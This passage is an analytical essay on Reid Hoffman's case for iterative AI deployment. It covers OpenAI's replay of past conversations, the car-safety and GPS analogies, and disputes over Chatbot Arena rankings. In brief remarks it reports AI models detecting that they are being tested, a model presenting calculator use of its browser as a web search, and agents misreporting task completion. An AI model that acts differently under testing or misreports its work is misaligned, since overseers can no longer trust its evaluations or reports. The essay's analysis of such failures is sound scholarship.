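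Real tests are better than this in some ways, because testers do not choose conversations at random. A red team looking for help with explosives concentrates on that subject and tries every method it knows. Testers have more trouble estimating how often faults will occur in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) states that most pre-release evaluations provide little evidence about this, because they cover too few situations, do not resemble normal use, and are often so artificial that a model can detect that it is being tested.

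OpenAI has since found a way to do more of the learning before release. Its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and the old model's final answer, has the new model write a replacement, and searches the new answers for faults. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Its estimates of how often a fault would occur were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so it might expect seven or fifteen cases where there were ten. Some estimates were much worse. The method would also have revealed, before release, that a model was using its web browser as a calculator and presenting this as a search.

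The invented fault is common enough for this method to catch, since replaying a million conversations should produce about ten examples without giving anyone bad advice. But OpenAI says it cannot expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and that a million samples would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. The formula above again gives about a 9.5% chance of catching such a failure.

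This result both supports and weakens the case for broad access. OpenAI has realistic conversations to replay only because millions of people had them with an earlier model. Once it has them, it needs fewer members of the public to discover the next model's faults, so the need to find familiar kinds of faults in a familiar kind of chatbot is no longer a very good justification for releasing it. Old conversations are a less reliable guide when a new model can do something its predecessors could not, because people will start asking it for different things.

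### Conditions for success

The method works only if someone notices the harm and connects it to the AI system. GPT-2 shows why making that connection can be difficult. OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but its best detector recognised only about 95% of the full model's writing, which the company did not consider good enough to rely on alone. It had earlier estimated that a practical detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. If people cannot reliably tell which articles came from GPT-2, a lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it was not misused. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

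The harm must also stay fairly small until the developer fixes its cause, and people must be able to recover from it. Correcting bad advice does not help someone who has already died from following it, and after some possible failures, such as a lasting loss of human control over AI, nobody could apply the lesson. OpenAI's preference for learning while the stakes are low assumes that the stakes rise slowly enough for people to notice. Hoffman made a related exception when he talked to Cowen, saying that if someone released a bot that could rewrite itself with nobody watching, "we should go capture it or kill it today".

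Finally, the developer needs a reason to correct the fault. Competition provides one if customers dislike the fault, but a much weaker one if they enjoy it or if someone else suffers the damage. Hoffman proposed legal liability for some of these cases. He told Cowen that developers should be liable wherever they are much better placed than individuals to provide safety, because liability is part of what will make them provide it. For example, an AI assistant should not book a non-refundable holiday in Hawaii without asking, and its maker should be accountable if it does.

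He suggested a large set of standard tests for how models handle dangerous requests. The developer would be responsible if the model failed a test in the set, such as an ordinary request for help with a bomb, and the user would be responsible for ingenious tricks outside it. This gives developers a clear target. It could also give them a reason to keep the set small, unless someone else chooses the tests and adds each new trick as it becomes known.

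### Hosted access and open weights

Hoffman's method also requires the developer to keep control of the model. A hosted chatbot runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can look for patterns of misuse, block a user, add a filter or replace the model overnight. A single correction reaches every user, including those who never heard about the fault. A bad update reaches them just as quickly, but the developer can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025.

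Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own machine, and the developer can't see how people use it unless they choose to say. The developer can publish a safer version, but users who prefer the unsafe one will keep it. They can also fine-tune the model to weaken its safeguards or to serve a new purpose, such as generating propaganda, as the Middlebury researchers did with GPT-2. Filters don't help either, because users can leave them out.

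Hoffman told Conversations with Tyler that he favoured "open access with safety provisions", and in the same conversation called open source less safe. He could hold both views because, although everybody gets to use the model either way, only a hosted service lets its developer act on what it learns. OpenAI had blurred this distinction a few months earlier in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which listed hosted access and open-sourcing together as ways to promote the use of AI. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI was more careful, and asked developers to consider, before sharing a model's weights, how a malicious person might modify it.

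Open weights have advantages for finding and fixing faults. Outside researchers can run experiments that a company would never permit on its own service, and a hospital can keep using a version it has tested without worrying that it will change. Other people can also repair the model and share the result. But careful users are the most likely to install the repair, while someone who wants dangerous advice has good reason to avoid it. A hosted service makes its users depend on one company, which decides what counts as a fault and who may have access. People who fear concentrated power more than misuse may reasonably find that dependence unacceptable.

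### Regulation by measurement

Hoffman does not expect developers to do all of this voluntarily. He favours advance rules against dangers such as terrorism and cybercrime, but told AI News that they should be narrowly targeted so that people can still do a wide range of other things. For most other concerns, he asks critics to define what they fear in measurable terms and start measuring it. If the number rises alarmingly, society can consider how to respond.

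Hoffman gave an example at the Council on Foreign Relations. If a government wanted to stop videos of terrorist acts from spreading on social media, he would have it charge companies according to the number of views, rather than order a fifteen-minute delay on everything people post. The government would specify how to count views and require companies to have auditors check the figures. The charge would be small for one view, substantial for 10,000 and larger still for 100,000. Companies could then find the cheapest way to avoid paying, which might be something no legislator would have thought of.

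This scheme is attractive because it holds companies to a result but lets them choose the method. It would work well for harms that are small, frequent and countable. Misleading answers about medicines might qualify, if auditors could agree on what was misleading. It would work badly for rare disasters, because the count stays at zero until it is too late, so Hoffman needs his narrow advance rules for those. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends largely on which kind of harm people think they face. The concern that AI could help amateurs make a pathogen belongs under the advance rules, even though nobody has yet produced data showing an alarming trend.

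Hoffman also prefers to regulate particular uses of AI more than the underlying technology. At the same event, he suggested bans only for severe, large-scale harm and said that warning labels or transparency might be enough in other cases, as with cigarettes. He wants companies to be able to explain which dangers they test for and what they are learning, but he would not slow development while governments work out the details. It takes time to design a new measurement and more time for it to show a trend, so regulators could still be collecting their first year of data when developers have moved on to another generation of models.

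Hoffman thinks that people from the industry have to help design the rules because almost nobody else understands the technology at full scale. Companies also hold most of the evidence. When OpenAI tried its replay method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection available to outsiders, its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. Outsiders can therefore learn something useful, but they see less than the company they are checking. Hoffman proposes a system modeled on corporate accounting, in which auditors would verify what a developer reports and the government could examine the results even if the public never saw them. That could work if the government chooses the questions and can get answers even when the company would rather not measure.

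## The comparison with cars and GPS

Hoffman's main evidence that a technology can reach the public first and become safe afterwards is the history of the car. At a conference in December 2023, he said that a society that considered only crashes and injuries would have no cars today and would be worse off (Sternlicht, 2023, *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to ‘fumble the future’*). The Wall Street Journal's *Reid Hoffman Says AI Isn’t an ‘Arms Race’* notes that *Superagency* likens AI now to the car at the start of the twentieth century. KQED's *In “SuperAgency,” Reid Hoffman Argues AI Will Empower, not Diminish, Us* quotes the authors' claim that cars brought "physical mobility" and AI brings "cognitive mobility".

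Kirkus found the comparisons in Hoffman and Beato's book oversimplified, and *AI Optimism, Agency and the Social Contract* called them "advocacy rather than analysis". But a simplified history can still be right, and the history of cars is fairly easy to check because American officials have counted road deaths for about a century.

### The argument of "Innovation Is Safety"

In "Innovation Is Safety", Hoffman and Beato argue that innovation, which people usually see as a source of risk, did most to make cars safe. Manufacturers sold crude and dangerous cars, and engineers learned from the crashes what was wrong. They responded with better brakes, bumpers, seat belts and eventually airbags.

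This equipment also made cars more useful. In Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman on AI ‘Superagency’*, Hoffman says people can drive at 50, 60 or 70 miles an hour because engineers improved brakes, seatbelts and the construction of the car. Companies have a commercial reason to provide safety when it lets their products do more. Hoffman adds that nobody could have invented all this equipment before there were cars, because "you only really discover by going down the road". In Inc.'s *Here’s How LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman Says AI Needs to Be Regulated* (2025), he similarly says that "you get on the road and then solve it as you go."

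The book's method for AI is more careful than this slogan. Hoffman and Beato want developers to start with limited groups of users, decide in advance how to measure success and failure, keep humans in charge, and be ready to withdraw a system that causes problems. The early car industry did almost none of this. If cars turned out well anyway, that might mean the precautions are unnecessary, or that society could recover from mistakes with cars.

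### A drive to the airport

Hoffman also uses driving to decide which risks deserve his attention. In *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience*, Liedtke (2025) asked him about AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton who now consider the technology a threat to humanity. Hoffman replied that he compares many risks with the drive to the airport, which is more dangerous than the flight. He doesn't worry much about a risk at the "automobile-level of percentage". He said the possibility that a risk is existential is a reason to put more energy into protection.

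It is unclear what percentage he means. At the recent American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, a 20-mile drive has about a one-in-four-million chance of killing somebody. Over a lifetime, an American's chance of dying in a car crash is closer to one in a hundred. Few people would worry about the first number, but a one-in-a-hundred chance of a catastrophe would alarm most of them.

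The number of people at stake also matters. If releasing an AI system had the same one-in-four-million chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive, the expected toll would be around 2,000 deaths, far more than anyone would accept for a trip to the airport. Hoffman avoids the mistake of ignoring this difference by treating existential risks separately, but the airport test then doesn't address Hinton's worry, which is existential.

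### Rules for drivers

The first laws fit Hoffman's story in some ways. He told Masters of Scale that people once considered cars so dangerous that someone had to walk in front with an orange flag, and that "we got rid of that regulation very quickly". He seems to mean Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of a road locomotive. It also set a speed limit of four miles an hour in the country and two in towns.

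Parliament wrote the law for heavy steam engines, two decades before Karl Benz built his motor car. In 1878 it let local authorities decide whether to require the flag, but someone still had to walk ahead of the vehicle, and it did not exempt light vehicles until 1896. Hoffman is wrong about the speed of the repeal, but the true history supports his argument better, because a precaution against steam engines stayed in force for 31 years and held back cars.

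American states let people drive and then made rules for drivers. Connecticut passed the first state speed law for cars in 1901, with limits of 12 miles an hour in towns and 15 elsewhere. Massachusetts and Missouri introduced driving licences in 1903, but Missouri did not test drivers until 1952, and South Dakota did not require a licence until 1954.

For about sixty years, lawmakers mostly blamed crashes on bad drivers and left the design of cars to manufacturers. Customers put little pressure on manufacturers either. *Car Culture* (Flink, 2010) describes an "unprecedented seller's market" in the early industry, when demand far exceeded supply and the public always hoped for more than manufacturers could deliver. A company that can sell every car it builds has little reason to spend money on crash protection.

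### How seat belts reached drivers

Seat belts are Hoffman's favourite example, but their history supports only part of his argument. According to Johnson (2021), in *Hitting the Books*, many cars in the 1950s had no belts, and the rest had poorly designed lap belts that did little in a crash. Volvo hired Nils Bohlin, an engineer who had worked on aircraft ejection seats, and in 1959 began selling cars with his three-point belt, which holds both the chest and the hips. Volvo also let other manufacturers use the patent. Third Bit's *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) points out that Volvo wanted to market its cars as safe.

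Volvo did this voluntarily, so the invention itself is a good example of innovation producing safety. But the knowledge behind it came only partly from watching people drive. Bohlin brought his from aviation, and the American pioneers Johnson mentions also worked largely outside the car industry. Hugh DeHaven studied how people survived plane crashes and falls, and John Stapp, an Air Force doctor, rode rocket sleds to learn how much deceleration a body could stand. Their work was much closer to laboratory testing than to iterative deployment.

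American manufacturers were slow to use what these researchers had learned. In 1965, when crashes were the fourth largest cause of death in the United States, the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. The Long and Short's *What Ralph Nader taught us about car safety* recounts his charge that the industry knew the benefits of cheap devices such as seat belts, padded dashboards and collapsible steering columns but had done nothing. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee in March 1966.

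The manufacturers had a partial excuse. Ford had advertised safety heavily in 1956 and offered seat belts as an option, but Chevrolet outsold it, and many people in Detroit concluded that safety did not sell. Wisconsin required front seat belts from the 1962 models onward, and other states followed. American makers fitted front lap belts as standard from 1964.

President Lyndon Johnson signed two federal safety acts on 9 September 1966, one for vehicles and one for roads. WTOP's *America 250 why speed without security is the biggest threat to innovation* (2026) describes them as the first coordinated federal effort on both. The first broad set of vehicle standards took effect in 1968 and included seat belts. Third Bit reports that car makers argued at every step that the new rule was premature, that customers would choose safety if they wanted it, and that regulation would kill innovation.

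Hoffman acknowledged this resistance at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said iterative deployment had worked for cars, but that this "didn't mean no regulation". The industry pushed back on seat belts, he said, and had to be made to fit them because it was "the right thing". This is a large concession, because it makes iterative deployment depend on a government that is willing and able to overrule the innovators.

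Even after every new car had seat belts, most people didn't wear them. The government required 1974 models to have a device that stopped the engine from starting until the front occupants buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement within about a year. Drivers could easily react the same way to the book's car that locks out drunk drivers.

The Australian state of Victoria made wearing a seat belt compulsory in 1970. New York became the first American state to do so in 1984, when only about 14% of Americans wore belts. By 2012, 86% did. Advertising and changing habits helped, but decades of urging people to buckle up had achieved little before the laws were passed.

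### Airbags, and the cost of waiting

Airbags took longer still. Inventors had shown in the 1950s that airbags could work, and GM sold about 10,000 cars with them in the mid-1970s. Third Bit notes that the government did not require them in all new cars until 1998. In between, one administration ordered automatic protection for front-seat occupants and the next cancelled the order. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled the cancellation unjustified and wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag".

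Airbags also show why Hoffman is right to care about experience on the road. Early ones inflated hard enough to protect an unbelted adult man, and between 1990 and 2008 they killed nearly 300 people, many of them children or small adults. In 1997, regulators began allowing gentler airbags, and later designs adjusted to the person in the seat. Airbags saved far more people than they killed, but neither the engineers nor the regulators who required them got the first designs right.

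Some rough arithmetic shows what the slow adoption of belts cost. Suppose 25,000 car occupants die in a year when 14% of people wear belts, roughly the American situation in the early 1980s. A lap and shoulder belt reduces a front-seat occupant's risk of death by about 45%. Without any belts, the number of deaths would have been

25,000 ÷ (1 − 0.45 × 0.14) ≈ 26,700

and with 86% of people wearing them it would have been

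26,700 × (1 − 0.45 × 0.86) ≈ 16,400

or about 8,600 fewer than the actual number. The real saving would have been smaller, because the last people to buckle up are often the most reckless drivers. Even so, ten years of delay plausibly cost tens of thousands of lives. Manufacturers were not to blame for all of them, since by then the belts were in the cars.

Manufacturers bear more of the blame for the steering column, which used to impale drivers in frontal crashes. A collapsible column protects drivers without their having to do anything. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, credits such columns with saving about 80,000 lives by 2012, or some 1,700 a year. Each year that manufacturers delayed a change they already understood probably led to a similar number of deaths.

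Holding back a safer product can kill people too. R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* argues that Congress caused many deaths by failing to pass two bills that would have sped up the arrival of driverless cars, and that delaying AI could do the same. The argument works if the cars are safer than human drivers wherever they operate. But haste can also cause delays. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a GM subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's permits, and a little over a year later GM stopped funding the taxi business.

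### What made driving safer

American officials measure road safety in deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, which allows for the growth in driving.

| Year | Road deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,300 | 24.09 |
| 1961 | 36,300 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,900 | 5.50 |
| 1976 | 45,500 | 3.25 |
| 2024 (estimate) | 39,300 | 1.20 |

Hoffman could cite the first 45 years, from 1921 to 1966, in support of his argument. The death rate fell by more than three quarters before there were any federal standards for new cars. It fell by an average of 3.2% a year in that period, compared with 2.6% a year from 1966 to 2024. Manufacturers improved brakes, tyres and lights during the early period, mostly without being required to. But governments also built better roads and installed traffic signals, drivers gained experience and doctors became better at treating injuries,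 so the fall can't be attributed to manufacturers alone.

Progress had also stopped by the time Congress acted. The rate rose by 12% between 1961 and 1966, perhaps partly because so many baby boomers were learning to drive. It then fell by 41% in ten years. The new standards contributed to the drop, as did safer highways and the national speed limit of 55 miles an hour that followed the 1973 oil crisis.

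The number of deaths per year almost quadrupled between 1921 and 1966, even though deaths per mile fell, because Americans drove about seventeen times as far. A chatbot could likewise give dangerous advice in a smaller share of conversations each year and still harm more people, if its use grew fast enough. Developers who reported only the failure rate would then show steady progress.

In a 2015 study, NHTSA statistician Charles Kahane tried to isolate the effect of safety equipment by starting with actual crash deaths and estimating how many more people would have died without each device. He calculated that safety technology saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. The number saved each year rose from 115 to 27,621 as more vehicles had the equipment and more people wore seat belts. Belts accounted for more than half of the total, while improved brakes, which Hoffman usually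 mentions first, accounted for about 18,000.

Kahane's total includes equipment that manufacturers installed before any rule required it, so it cannot be divided neatly between innovation and regulation. The benefits of seat belts depended on both. A private company invented the modern belt, governments required manufacturers to install it, and other governments required people to wear it. Without the laws, most Americans would probably have left their belts unused for many more years.

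Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, is a better example for Hoffman. Mercedes-Benz began selling it in 1995. Its use on the road let researchers compare the crash records of cars with and without it, and they found large benefits. In 2007, NHTSA wrote a rule that made it standard on all new cars by the 2012 model year, extending the benefit to people who would not have paid extra for it. The process took about sixteen years and met with much less resistance than airbags had.

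### Safer cars and riskier driving

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the federal standards had not reduced road deaths. He worked out how the death rate had varied with income, alcohol, speed, the number of young drivers and other factors between 1947 and 1965, and used this to predict how many people would have died up to 1972 without the standards. Engineering studies implied that the actual number should have been about 20% lower than his prediction, but it was about the same. He concluded that drivers who felt better protected took more risks, so fewer occupants died but more pedestrians did.

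Other researchers criticized both Peltzman's data and his statistics. Leon Robertson compared regulated cars with older ones in the late 1970s and found that the standards had saved thousands of occupants' lives a year without increasing pedestrian deaths. John Graham and Steven Garber showed in 1984 that reasonable changes to Peltzman's model could produce an estimate that the standards saved many lives. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied state seat belt laws in 2003 and found that belts saved occupants' lives, though fewer than the government claimed, and did not significantly increase deaths among other road users. These studies suggest that riskier driving may offset some of the benefit of safer cars, but nowhere near all of it.

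The effect varies with the device. Drivers can feel better brakes, but they may forget they are wearing a belt because it does not change how the car handles. A summary of Hoffman and Beato names anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering during an emergency stop, as a success of iteration. NHTSA found in 2009 that they reduced non-fatal crashes by 6% in cars but had almost no overall effect on fatal ones. They prevented some collisions with pedestrians, but more cars ran off the road. In a study of Munich taxis, drivers with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as colleagues without them, and observers judged that they drove more aggressively.

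Hoffman's version of the story resembles Peltzman's. When he says that brakes and belts let people drive at 70 miles an hour, he means that drivers have exchanged some of their extra safety for speed. That can be worthwhile, since people value faster travel, but it means that better safety equipment does not necessarily make an activity safer. An AI company with better monitoring might likewise use it to justify releasing a more dangerous model. Its customers would gain a more capable product, but everybody might face the same risk as before.

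### Where AI resembles the car

Tests before sale can miss how cars and AI models behave in use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. The deception came to light because researchers had measured the exhaust on real roads. AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested too, although nobody has to program them to do it. Both cases support Hoffman's preference for watching a product in use, but drivers did not discover the pollution by driving, and finding it required independent researchers with the right instruments.

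Fortune's *A radical look at auto safety* (2015) reports Malcolm Gladwell's argument that the public thinks a car is either faulty or not, while engineers regard imperfections and compromises as inevitable. Chatbots are similar in that none will be free of faults, so somebody has to decide which faults are tolerable. Current American rules give car companies much freedom in how they comply with such decisions. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA buys some to check and can order recalls. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) presents this system as agile enough to support both safety and innovation.

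Today, a manufacturer must meet every applicable standard before it sells the first car of a new model, and it crash-tests many prototypes to check that it does. Hoffman draws his lesson from the cars of about 1900, and someone who drew it from today's cars would ask AI developers to do much more before release.

### Where it does not

Hosted AI is easier to fix than a car when something goes wrong. A recall usually works only if each owner brings the car in. GM recalled nearly 27 million vehicles in 2014 at a cost of $4.1 billion, according to Fortune. Some had an ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags, a fault that people inside GM had known about for roughly a decade. A fund GM set up eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. Improvements in new models also take years to spread, because the average vehicle on American roads is more than twelve years old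 (*Regulating Robotaxis*, 2026).

A developer can update a hosted model without any of this, but open-weight models are even harder to recall than cars. Some cars are beginning to work like hosted models. After the 2023 accident, Cruise changed the software in all 950 of its driverless cars. But updates can make a product worse. Selinger and Cahn's *Move Slow and Upgrade* begins with a driver on a snowy road in a new car. The windscreen fogs up, and the redesigned controls make it harder to clear than the old knob or button did. Cars with the old knob were still on the road when those controls arrived, but users of a hosted chatbot often have no old version to return to.

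AI also spreads far faster than cars did. According to Flink, the United States had 458,500 registered motor vehicles in 1910, about fourteen years after Americans began selling cars commercially. ChatGPT passed that number of users within its first week. Society had decades to invent traffic lights, driving tests and car insurance before most people owned a car, and it still acted slowly. Hoffman told Knowledge at Wharton that AI especially frightens people because "it's an agent" and because few people now trust institutions. The history of car safety gives them some reason for distrust, since Congress did not act until 1966, even though cars were visibly killing tens of thousands of people a year.

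Cars also crash separately, even when they share a defect. The 50,900 deaths of 1966 came from tens of thousands of crashes, and investigators could examine the wreckage of each one before the next. Copies of an AI model share the same weaknesses, and one person who finds a way around its safeguards can publish the method for everyone else to use. A single use of AI could also do far more damage than a single car, for example by helping someone release a pathogen. Society can learn from car crashes because each one is small compared with society as a whole, but some AI failures might leave no chance to try again.

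People outside the car have benefited least from this learning. Buyers will pay to protect their families, but few will pay more for a bonnet that injures pedestrians less. American pedestrian deaths rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022, while cars became steadily safer for the people inside them. NHTSA did not propose a standard for protecting a pedestrian's head in a collision until 2024. If AI follows this pattern, people who are not customers will have to wait for a government to protect them.

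### GPS

*Superagency* also compares AI to the Global Positioning System (GPS), the network of American military satellites that receivers use to determine their location. Hoffman and Beato treat GPS as a model of industry and government working together for the public, and they hope AI will become an "informational GPS" that helps people find their way without choosing their destination. The example illustrates agency well, because a driver with a map app can go to more places and can still ignore the app's advice.

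GPS is weaker as a case for early public access. The US Defense Department launched the first satellite in 1978. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course in 1983, President Reagan promised that civilians everywhere could use the system for free. But the military feared that enemies would use it to aim weapons, so it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. Civilian receivers could be wrong by up to about 100 metres, which was good enough for a ship at sea but not for finding the right street.

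This restriction caused problems, and people found ways around it. During the Gulf War of 1991, the military switched it off because it was short of military receivers and many of its troops were using civilian ones. Another government agency, the US Coast Guard, later broadcast corrections that restored much of the accuracy near the coast. Hoffman could fairly cite this as evidence that restrictions on a useful technology are hard to maintain.

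President Clinton ended the degradation of the civilian GPS signal in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved about tenfold overnight. The satellite navigation that Hoffman and Beato admire became practical for ordinary drivers only then, 22 years after the first launch. The government controlled the satellites throughout, and before giving everyone the better signal, it had shown that it could still deny GPS to an enemy in a particular region.

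## Public rankings of chatbots as a form of testing

Chatbot users had a public ranking within six months of ChatGPT's launch, whereas American car buyers had no official crash-test ratings until the late 1970s, some eighty years after the first cars went on sale. In "Testing, Testing, 1, 2, ∞", the fifth chapter of *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato present continual, open testing of this sort as a check on developers that works faster than law.

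In *The Anti-Bookclub Tackles 'Superagency'*, a podcast episode hostile to the book, Bender and Hanna (2025) read out a passage in which Hoffman and Beato call AI developers "extreme data nerds". Hoffman and Beato write that developers test a model in hundreds of ways, invent more tests to see how well the first ones work, and publish the findings in white papers. Rivals, journalists and customers can compare the published scores, and a poor score can embarrass a company long before a legislature drafts a bill.

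Bender and Hanna reply that AI developers do their testing badly, and that a company publishes a white paper to avoid peer review. Their better objection is about who takes part. The chapter quotes Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science and society, who wants computer scientists to look at their work as a member of the public would. Hanna complains that Hoffman and Beato treat the public as users, who must opt in to a product to have any say in it. Bender adds that software also affects people who never use it.

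Most benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They are cheap to run and repeatable, and some test safety directly, such as ToxicChat, which covers toxic conversations. But the questions can leak into a model's training data, and many ordinary requests have no single right answer. Chatbot Arena, which the chapter also discusses, avoids both problems by letting visitors ask whatever they like and judge the answers themselves. Its founders' argument for this approach is close to Hoffman's. In its introduction to a conversation with them, the venture capital firm a16z suggests that a vote among millions of users may be the best way to test a model.

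### How votes become a rating

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a request and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they ask for comparisons because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to apply the same marking scheme. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and they found that the crowd agreed well with expert raters.

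A simple percentage of wins would be unfair to a model that mostly faced strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every chatbot a strength and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths. If *a* and *b* are the strengths of models A and B,

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

A computer then finds the set of strengths that best fits all the votes. Arena publishes them on a scale borrowed from chess, on which a lead of *d* points means

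P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For a lead of 100 points this is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.562), or about 64%.

| Lead in rating points | Expected share of wins, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| 11 | 51.6% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

If model A leads model B by 100 points and B leads model C by another 100, A should beat C in 76% of votes, even if A and C have never been compared directly. Arena can therefore rank dozens of models without comparing every pair, but only if the comparisons are a fair sample and people keep asking roughly the same kinds of question.

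The rating formula uses only the differences between models' ratings. Adding 100 points to every rating leaves its predictions unchanged, so the ranking would not change if all developers released models that were more dangerous by the same amount. The formula also counts a loss the same whether the answer was slightly long-winded or recommended a lethal dose.

### Private tests and selective results

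A ranking that matters to the industry gives developers a reason to try to raise their rank. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines data on 2 million Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It was co-written by Sayash Kapoor, who also co-wrote the essay on AI as normal technology, and several people who work at Cohere. Cohere enters its own models on the site and began the study after noticing that one of them appeared less often than competing models.

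Researchers found that Arena let some developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10 active in the first three months of 2025. The researchers saw no private tests by academic labs. A Google model reached first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took first place the next day. Laws don't work that quickly, but the researchers doubted that Google could have retaken first place so soon without testing several versions at once.

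Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result because every score depends partly on luck. If a developer enters ten identical models, one will happen to get more favorable votes, and its score will overstate its strength. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052. With that gap, the higher-scoring copy would be expected to win only about 52% of votes against the other, yet four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

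They also simulated the advantage of testing several versions, but their paper gives two figures that are hard to reconcile. Its summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the detailed account gives about 50 points from 20.

In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site's team objected that the simulation had nothing to do with real votes, because the researchers had chosen how widely the imaginary models varied. The team estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain would fade as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the identical models' margins of error overlapped, so their scores did not really differ.

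The two sides are partly answering different questions. After 3,000 votes, a rating typically has an error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would be rated roughly 14 points too high. Arena's figure is therefore about right for luck alone. But a developer's private versions are seldom identical, and the more they vary, the more the developer gains by picking the best. The Cohere experiments cannot show how much, because even the scores of the two different versions had overlapping margins of error.

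Arena considers that second kind of gain legitimate, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if the public gets the version that wins votes, but Meta released a different version of Llama 4. Willison quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that Arena is skewed toward uses that are often not what "any normal person" does in a product, and that the released model ranked lower because Meta had not tuned it for the site.

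Developers can also learn what Arena's voters like by studying their requests. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. They trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of material but varied the share that came from Arena. On a test built from Arena questions, the copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a Llama model, while the copy trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The second copy scored slightly lower on a separate test of general knowledge, with 65.9% compared to 66.5%. The team behind Arena replied that the test built from Arena questions has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so it cannot show how human voters would have chosen. That is a fair objection to the win rates, but it doesn't explain why general knowledge failed to improve as well.

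The two sides disagreed less about open models' share of votes than Arena's criticism suggested. Arena accused the researchers of reporting a share of only 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%, but the 8.8% covered only fully open-source models. The researchers counted models with only open weights separately, and their two figures add up to 38.6%. Arena also denied favouring anyone. It said its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many versions as it had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI.

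Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit developers to perhaps three private versions at a time. The Arena team promised only to mark retired models clearly and, if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, to label the winner's score provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes after release. The later version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, kept the finding about 27 private versions.

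Hoffman and Beato, who wrote that people in AI test their tests, could claim this episode as a success. Outsiders used largely public data to find faults in the most influential test, and its operators changed some of their rules. But it took a competitor with a grievance to do this, and Cohere had first raised the matter with Arena in November 2024, five months before the paper came out.

### A company that tests agents

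Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang were doctoral students at Berkeley when they launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. Contrary Research dates the company that grew out of it, now called Arena, to 2025, with Angelopoulos as chief executive and Chiang as chief technology officer. According to Sacra's *Arena as Live Benchmark for Agents*, the company can also use its public ranking system to sell private evaluations to AI labs and other businesses. This creates a conflict of interest similar to that of car magazines that review their advertisers' products, but harder for the public to see.

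People have also bet millions of dollars on Arena's rankings, according to a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026). The speaker also cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who found that the rankings did not match his own preferences and worried that teams were improving their models' performance on Arena rather than the models themselves. Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to win votes.

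By the middle of 2026, Arena was testing more than conversation. In its Agent Mode, a user gives one instruction, and an agent plans, browses and writes code in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment, to complete the task. Chiang (2026) spoke about building evaluations for agents in *Closing Keynote*, a conference talk that July. Testing agents is a sensible response to how people now use AI, but it makes voting harder. A user can tell that a poem is dull by reading it, but may have to go through an agent's work to judge whether it has finished a long task. When Arena launched the mode, its staff wrote that agents are more likely to misreport completion as tasks grow more complex.

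### Preference and harm

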